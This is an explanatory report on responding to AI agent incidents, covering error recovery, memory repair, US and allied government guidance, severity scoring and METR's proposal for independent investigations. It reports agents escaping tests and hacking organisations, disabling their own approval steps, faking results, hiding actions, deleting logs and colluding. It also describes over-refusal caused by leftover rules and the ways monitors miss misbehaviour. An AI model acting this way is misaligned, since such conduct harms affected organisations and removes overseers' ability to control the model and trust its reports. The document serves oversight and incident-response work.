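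Both guided versions improved on the baseline, but the raters' preferences don't show how often the agent fully repaired the harm. Raters could prefer one attempt even if both left the spreadsheet public. The researchers also created each harmful situation by script and told the agent what had gone wrong, so the agent didn't have to notice its own mistake.

### Should the agent that erred make the repair?

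The agent that made the error is already running, has access to the system and can start a repair in seconds. It also has a record of what it did. But another agent or a person can usually read that record, so having it is less of an advantage than a human employee's memory would be. The original agent may still hold the false belief that caused the error.

Agents correct many of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that they recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within a couple of steps. These figures include many local errors that the agent could fix by continuing its work.

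Errors that leave lasting damage without any warning are much harder to recover from. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 such errors from agents' ordinary attempts at tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored each situation just after the error and had up to 12 models continue from it. A run counted as a complete recovery only if it corrected the error, left protected data intact and finished the task. In the customer-service tests, the agent also had to tell the customer about the error.

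The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of its recoveries unaided and 27% with a repair plan. Across all the models, the average was 2% unaided and 5% with a plan. Some of the errors had no known fix. But even when the researchers had demonstrated a fix, the best model completed only 54% of recoveries with a plan in the two groups of tests it ran. Telling the models that an error had occurred, or where it was, made little difference.

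The experiment shows that reading the record isn't enough to ensure that an agent corrects an error. In one group of tests, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Some models kept changing the customer's affected account or phone line without ever correcting the error. About one in ten runs that corrected an error with the help of a plan later undid the correction. Most runs in the experiment continued from another model's error, so the results don't directly show how well an agent repairs its own.

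Xiao and colleagues also found that prepared remedies help. When they removed the remedies from AIR's rules and let the agents devise their own, the share of successful repairs fell from 92% to 81% for the robot and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent, and repairs took about 30% longer.

Whether speed justifies the risk of a second error depends on how fast the harm is growing. Suppose a data leak costs $100 a minute, and the agent could stop it in one minute while a person would need 30. Using the agent would save $2,900. If its repair has a 10% chance of causing a second error, the repair is still worth trying if that error would cost less than $29,000. An error in deleting a misplaced message would cost far less than that, but an error in overwriting a database probably wouldn't.

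One reasonable approach is to let the agent take a few prepared steps to stop the harm, and leave restoration to a person or a separate system. *POLAR* (2026) describes one such system, STRATUS, which keeps a list of executed actions and has a separate agent reverse them when necessary. POLAR works out how to undo an action before the agent takes it, so a person can inspect the undo steps before approving the action.

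Even a simple retry can cause harm. If the refund agent sends a payment and gets no reply, the money may or may not have left the account. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that retrying blindly creates a duplicate payment. The agent should first check with the payment service, or use a reference number that makes the service ignore a second copy.

### Repairing an agent's memory

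An agent that stores notes can repeat an error long after someone has repaired the damage. Suppose the refund agent wrongly records that tickets in one fare class are always refundable. A supervisor blocks the next bad payment, but the note remains. By the time the airline deletes it, the agent has used it to write a weekly summary and a procedure, and the baggage agent has copied the procedure.

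*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that learn from their own experience. It distinguishes between blocking an action, repairing a record, and repairing the record's descendants, meaning everything that the agents derived from it. The airline has done only the first two. The survey advises isolating the suspect record and tracing its descendants before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence of where the error spread. The airline should then state which descendants it has repaired and tested, and which it couldn't reach.

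Few researchers have tested this kind of repair. Chen and colleagues compare 12 groups of evaluations, none of which directly tests whether a system can restore an earlier state or verify that a deletion took effect throughout the system.

*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) first withdraws every stored item that a faulty record influenced, then adds back only replacements that have passed a check. This stops other agents from using the affected items during the repair, but it requires a complete record of what influenced what. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) traces the effects of a faulty memory and reruns only the affected work, leaving conclusions that have independent support unchanged. Neither method can recover money that the agent has already sent.

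Correcting an agent's history without correcting the system can make things worse. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested 319 situations in which an agent had saved a wrong value. Editing the agent's history to show that it had entered the right value reduced its share of correct later answers from 50% to 44%. Adding the right value as a separate note raised that share. The edited history may have led the agent to believe that the system was already correct. Responders should therefore repair the system first and add a note about the correction, leaving the original mistake in the history.

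The rules AIR derives are also a kind of memory. If an incident turns out to be a false alarm, the operator has to find and remove the rule that came from it, or the agent will keep refusing legitimate work.

### Repairs in a system people are using

In most of these experiments, little else changes while the agent makes its repair, but in a live system people keep working. Suppose PocketOS had simply restored Friday's database on Sunday. That would have been a perfect repair in a laboratory test, but in practice it would have erased any bookings the car-rental companies had entered on Saturday.

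In laboratory tests, researchers can also check every outcome. Xiao and colleagues judged by hand whether each incident had occurred and whether the repair had worked. An airline learns only of the wrong refunds that somebody notices, so it can't calculate what share its checks detect. It could estimate that share by having people examine a random sample of refunds that raised no alarm.

The test tasks don't show how often errors happen in ordinary work either, because researchers chose them for their risks or for the errors they contained. They also can't show how a bank, a regulator or an angry customer will respond when an agent tries to correct an error.

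An operator can learn more from drills on a copy of its own system. It could introduce a known error, let simulated customers keep booking, and then have the agent attempt the repair. The drill succeeds if the old data is back, the new bookings are still there and no passenger has received the same refund twice.

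## US guidance of October 2026 and independent investigation

NIST, NSA and CISA also recommended drills in guidance published on October 16, 2026. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that might occur while organisations train and test advanced AI agents. It is mainly for organisations whose highly capable agents work on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards are a particular concern.

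The guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened.

"SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's preferred term for AI. The term doesn't imply that a system outperforms people. The agencies define an SI agent as a system that takes in information and acts on its own towards a goal, which would include the airline's refund agent. Airlines are a secondary audience, though, since the agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy highly capable agents. In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) encouraged all organisations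 that use the technology to adopt the practices.

| Stage | Practices | Place in NIST's general framework |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready | Govern, Identify and Protect |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and secure the monitors | Detect |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity | Respond |
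| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work | Recover |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Inform the public | Parts of Respond and Recover |

Most of the preparation the agencies recommend is ordinary security work, such as giving agents only the access they need, managing credentials carefully, keeping clean copies of systems to restore from, and sending any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway. They also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, as security engineers already expect attackers to do.

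Nine of the ten technical controls refer to existing security guidance. The exception is a recommendation to give agents instructions that state the scope and limits of their task, something security teams have never had a reason to do for an intruder.

### What counts as a control incident

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach explicit or implicit limits set by their operator. The limits must be meant to define the task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the organisation.

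NIST, NSA and CISA compare this with NIST's general definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that endanger systems or information without lawful authority, and violations of law or security policy. In a control incident an AI system causes the trouble, while in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when agents in a test break into another company's systems.

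| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies customer files with a stolen password | No | Yes |
| An attacker's planted text makes the refund agent pay a stranger | No, because the attacker instructed it | Yes |
| Agents in a test break into another company unprompted | Yes | Yes |
| The refund agent books 40 hotel rooms for stranded passengers | Yes, because its job is refunds | Probably not |
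| The refund agent misreads a fare rule and pays too much | Probably not, because paying refunds is its job | Probably not |

The attack tools in CISA's November alert also belong only in the right-hand column, because a criminal has told them to break in, no matter how independently they work. Zurier names several of these tools, including Artex, PentAGI and HexStrike.

The hotel bookings are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. They endanger no system or data, but if the airline's acceptable-use policy forbids its agents from making bookings, they also meet the second half of NIST's general definition. Whether an event fits one definition or both can depend on the airline's written policies.

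Many agent errors are not control incidents. An agent can do a lot of harm without leaving its assigned task, for example by overpaying refunds, and an airline that recorded only control incidents would miss most of its agent's wrong refunds. But the definition doesn't require harm, so an agent that switches off its own approval step and then pays only correct refunds has still caused a control incident.

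A careless operator may record fewer control incidents than a careful one because its agent has fewer limits to breach. The word "implicit" reduces this problem but does not remove it. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to respond to comments without asking, so it is debatable whether the agent broke any limit by publishing an attack on Scott Shambaugh.

Excluding planted instructions sends responders to the right remedy, because those cases involve an attacker they need to look for. But responders should apply the exclusion to each action separately. If hidden text tells the refund agent to pay a stranger, and the agent then deletes the payment log without being told to, the hidden text explains the payment but not the deletion. Orders from another of the operator's agents are harder to classify. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent acted on an order from another to go ahead.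 Neither OpenAI nor an outside adversary had given that order, so the action seems to count as uninstructed.

The simpler description in the NSA's press release covers any significant action by an agent that affects the real world in a way the user didn't intend. This would include actions caused by planted instructions, since users don't intend those either, and could leave out an escape that someone stops inside the test environment. An organisation that wants to compare its counts with others' should use the definition in the guidance itself.

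### Severity scores and near misses

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend clear criteria and severity scores for both incidents and near misses. They name two factors, both absent from NIST's older ranking: the effect on internal or external systems and the agent's actions. They leave the scoring system to future work.

Scoring the action as well as its effect matters when an agent does something alarming that causes little damage. Suppose the airline scores each factor from 1 to 5. Booking one hotel room without permission might score 2 for the action and 2 for the effect, while switching off the approval step and then paying correct refunds might score 5 and 1. The hotel booking is more serious if the airline ranks by effect alone. Averaging the scores puts the approval case higher, but only at 3, the same as an incident that is moderate on both factors. The airline would do better to use the higher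 of the two scores, which rates the approval case at 5.

A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but posed an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. NIST's general definition of an incident already includes imminent threats, so only "reasonably foreseeable" is new. Security teams can't investigate every failed attack from the internet because there are too many. But an agent that tries to get around a limit belongs to the operator and will probably keep doing the same job, so its failed attempts are much more useful to study.

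There may still be too many near misses to investigate. If a developer runs 20,000 agents a day and one in 50 attempts something that a control blocks, that is 400 possible near misses. The developer could begin with those where luck prevented the incident. Suppose an agent had permission to switch off its approval step and failed only because the server was down for maintenance. It would succeed if it tried again with the server running, whereas an agent without that permission would be stopped by a working control.

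### Evidence and the decision to stop

The classification of an agent's harmful action depends on whether anyone told the agent to take it, so investigators need to keep a record of what the agent read as well as what it did. A log of payments would show that the refund agent paid a stranger, but the hidden text would appear only in the passenger's message.

The agencies warn against relying solely on AI systems to watch and restrain other AI systems, according to Johnson. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, told Congress in October that frontier companies already rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is so much data.

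People can't read every run, but they can check the AI monitors by reading a random sample. If a monitor overlooks serious misbehaviour in 1% of runs, a person who reads 300 random runs has a 95% chance of finding at least one of those cases. If it overlooks misbehaviour in one run in 10,000, the chance is only about 3%, so sampling is much better at catching common failures than rare ones.

The agencies also recommend that organisations write a policy in advance that sets out responses to defined scenarios, automate its enforcement, and build ways to block or terminate agents quickly after an incident or near miss. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives, once they know the risks, to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

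Involving executives could delay an urgent stop. If an alert arrives at 2 a.m. and briefing an executive takes three hours, the agents can keep working until 5 a.m. A sensible arrangement is to let software or the person on call stop a run immediately, and to have executives decide whether to pause the whole project and when it can restart.

### Before the agent runs again

Practice 7, on verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume, differs most from intrusion response. A team recovering from a break-in also checks its systems before returning them to service, but after an agent incident the team must also decide whether the agent that caused it can resume work.

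The agencies recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems playing the attacker. They advise using AI only where it couldn't harm critical systems if it exceeded the agreed limits.

Such tests can expose a bad repair, but they can't show that a large group of agents is safe. Suppose a developer wants to run 20,000 agents with no more than a 5% chance that any of them escapes. If the attempts are independent, each agent can have at most about a one in 390,000 chance of escaping. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 1.2 million attempts without an escape. The developer therefore also needs to remove routes altogether. Single-use infrastructure, another recommended control, does this by leaving agents no shared service to meet on.

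Better containment also leaves the agents' reasons for trying to get out unchanged, as OpenAI found after restarting its tests on July 7. Combining the agencies' advice with that experience gives five conditions for a restart:

- Every copy of the agent involved has stopped, and responders have removed the accounts, notes and keys it left behind.
- People have tried the old route and looked for others.
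- The monitors raise an alarm when someone repeats the original behaviour.
- Something in the task, instructions or training that contributed to the behaviour has changed.
- An executive who knows the remaining risks has approved the restart.

An airline doesn't need to do all of this after one wrong refund, but doing so would be reasonable after its agent switched off an approval step, even if no money was lost.

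General guidance may improve. In May 2026, NIST brought together more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report and lists areas for future work, including an update to NIST's main incident response guide, evidence collection, information sharing, and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. Until the guidance improves, companies that only deploy agents have to adapt advice written for developers.

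### The May guidance puts caution before efficiency

Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand had given deployers more direct advice in May 2026. They put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Before automating a repetitive process, an organisation should consider whether it could drop the process instead.

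Taken literally, this would rule out the refund agent, which handles passengers' personal details and pays out money. But the risk of a task depends partly on how the operator sets it up. The worst likely outcome is much less serious if the payment system caps the daily total and sends refunds only to the original card than if the agent can pay anyone. Payment limits don't make the personal details less sensitive, though, so using the agent would still exceed what the advice allows.

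Putting reversibility first causes delays. If the airline held every refund for 24 hours so that it could cancel the wrong ones, a thousand passengers a day would wait for their money because of five errors. Holding only large or unusual refunds would keep much of the protection and delay far fewer people. Airlines that compete on speed will be tempted to skip even that, which is a good reason to decide on the delay before the agent goes live.

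The two sets of guidance also divide up the problem differently. ASD's ACSC treats AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity and discusses attacks on agents together with agents' own unexpected behaviour. In its main example of behaviour risk, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. Under the October definition this isn't a control incident, because an adversary asked for the deletion. Another ACSC example, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates to avoid restarts, would probably qualify.

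The broader approach works well for designing a system, since tighter permissions would protect the logs from both an insider and a mistaken agent. After an incident, the October guidance's distinction is more useful, because the company with the deleted logs should investigate the insider, while the company with the missing updates should change the agent's goal.

### Are victims left exposed?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the October guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". However, Practice 8 of the guidance is to coordinate with affected parties, and the preparations include a channel for outsiders to report incidents and send information.

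But a victim can use a developer's reporting channel only if it knows which developer to contact, and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken in. Developers can't warn victims until they discover what their agents have done. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models were responsible. The agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. For victims who rely on the developer to warn them, the practices on monitoring matter more than the one on coordination, because the developer can't warn them promptly if it is slow to detect the incident.

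The practices are also voluntary, so they give victims no right to a warning. A developer that fears lawsuits or bad publicity may wait until it is certain before warning a victim, who may meanwhile be investigating with only part of the evidence. Parnes's criticism is therefore largely fair, although the problem is more the lack of obligation than the practices themselves.

Government could help match victims with developers. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both sent the same agency details of the outside account they found, the agency could have connected the two cases before the companies did. Practice 9 would supply the developer's report. The victim's report could come through Countershift, an FBI programme announced on December 1 that, according to Zurier, aims to simplify the reporting of possible intrusions. Officials would still have to compare the two sets of reports, and the developer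 would have to notice that something is wrong.

### METR's proposal for outside investigations

A developer that reports its own incident also decides what to investigate. The week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that companies log agent incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. The October guidance also recommends partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators, but doesn't put them in charge of investigations.

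In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR had already counted 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, gaining extra privileges, faking results or hiding what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and non-public information to the report. The incidents show that the problem isn't confined to one company. The count includes only documented cases, and if researchers are right about the number of escapes over the summer, the true total is far higher.

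According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably deal with the cause. A company needs that judgement before it restarts an agent, because containment tests can't show whether the cause has been fixed.

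Investigators would need enough access to run the models in similar situations, read complete records, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and a narrower one to come first to give the public the basic facts.

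### What outsiders could examine at OpenAI

The proposal had a partial trial when OpenAI invited in three outside researchers after the Hugging Face incident. Two worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on contract to METR. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises. After they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

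| What METR's proposal calls for | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Complete records | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files, with a small part of the activity missing |
| The ability to run the models | Free use of OpenAI's API for experiments |
| Access to staff | Staff who answered questions during the visits |
| A search for causes in training | Earlier incidents from training were out of scope |
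| A judgement on planned fixes | OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem were out of scope |

The researchers had generous access to what the agents had done, and so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". But the scope excluded the questions that matter most for a restart, as well as OpenAI's own investigation and the later compromise of its infrastructure. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work can't confirm what the company wrote.

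Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 of free API credits. The credits paid for research rather than salaries, so they are a weaker conflict of interest than a fee. They still make investigators dependent on the company, because studying more than a thousand very long records would be hard without the credits.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers could state whether they thought something important was missing, and they wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they had noted it. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on the researchers' willingness to object. They worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledge that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They also changed some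 of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but they stand by their conclusions.

Critics cited by Johnson object that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood, and ask why they don't use established security firms. Those firms would be better at tracing stolen credentials and checking repaired servers, but they have less experience working out why a model kept attacking after recognising that the attack was out of bounds. Investigating a serious incident therefore probably requires both kinds of organisation. Hiring a security firm wouldn't ensure independence either, because the firm would normally be paid for the work and hope for more business.

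Investigations on this scale are too expensive to run for every incident. Repeating the OpenAI inquiry for all 44 of METR's cases would take 264 days on site and $17.6 million in credits. This makes a common severity scale more urgent, because without one each company can decide which incidents are bad enough to show to outsiders.

With a legal right of access, investigators wouldn't have to worry about whether developers would invite them back. Until they have that right, developers could sign agreements with them before an incident occurs. An agreement could set the severity score that triggers an inquiry, include training and planned fixes in the inquiry's scope, limit redactions to stated grounds such as security and trade secrets, and name a third party to settle disputes. A developer is more likely to accept such terms before it knows what the investigators will find.
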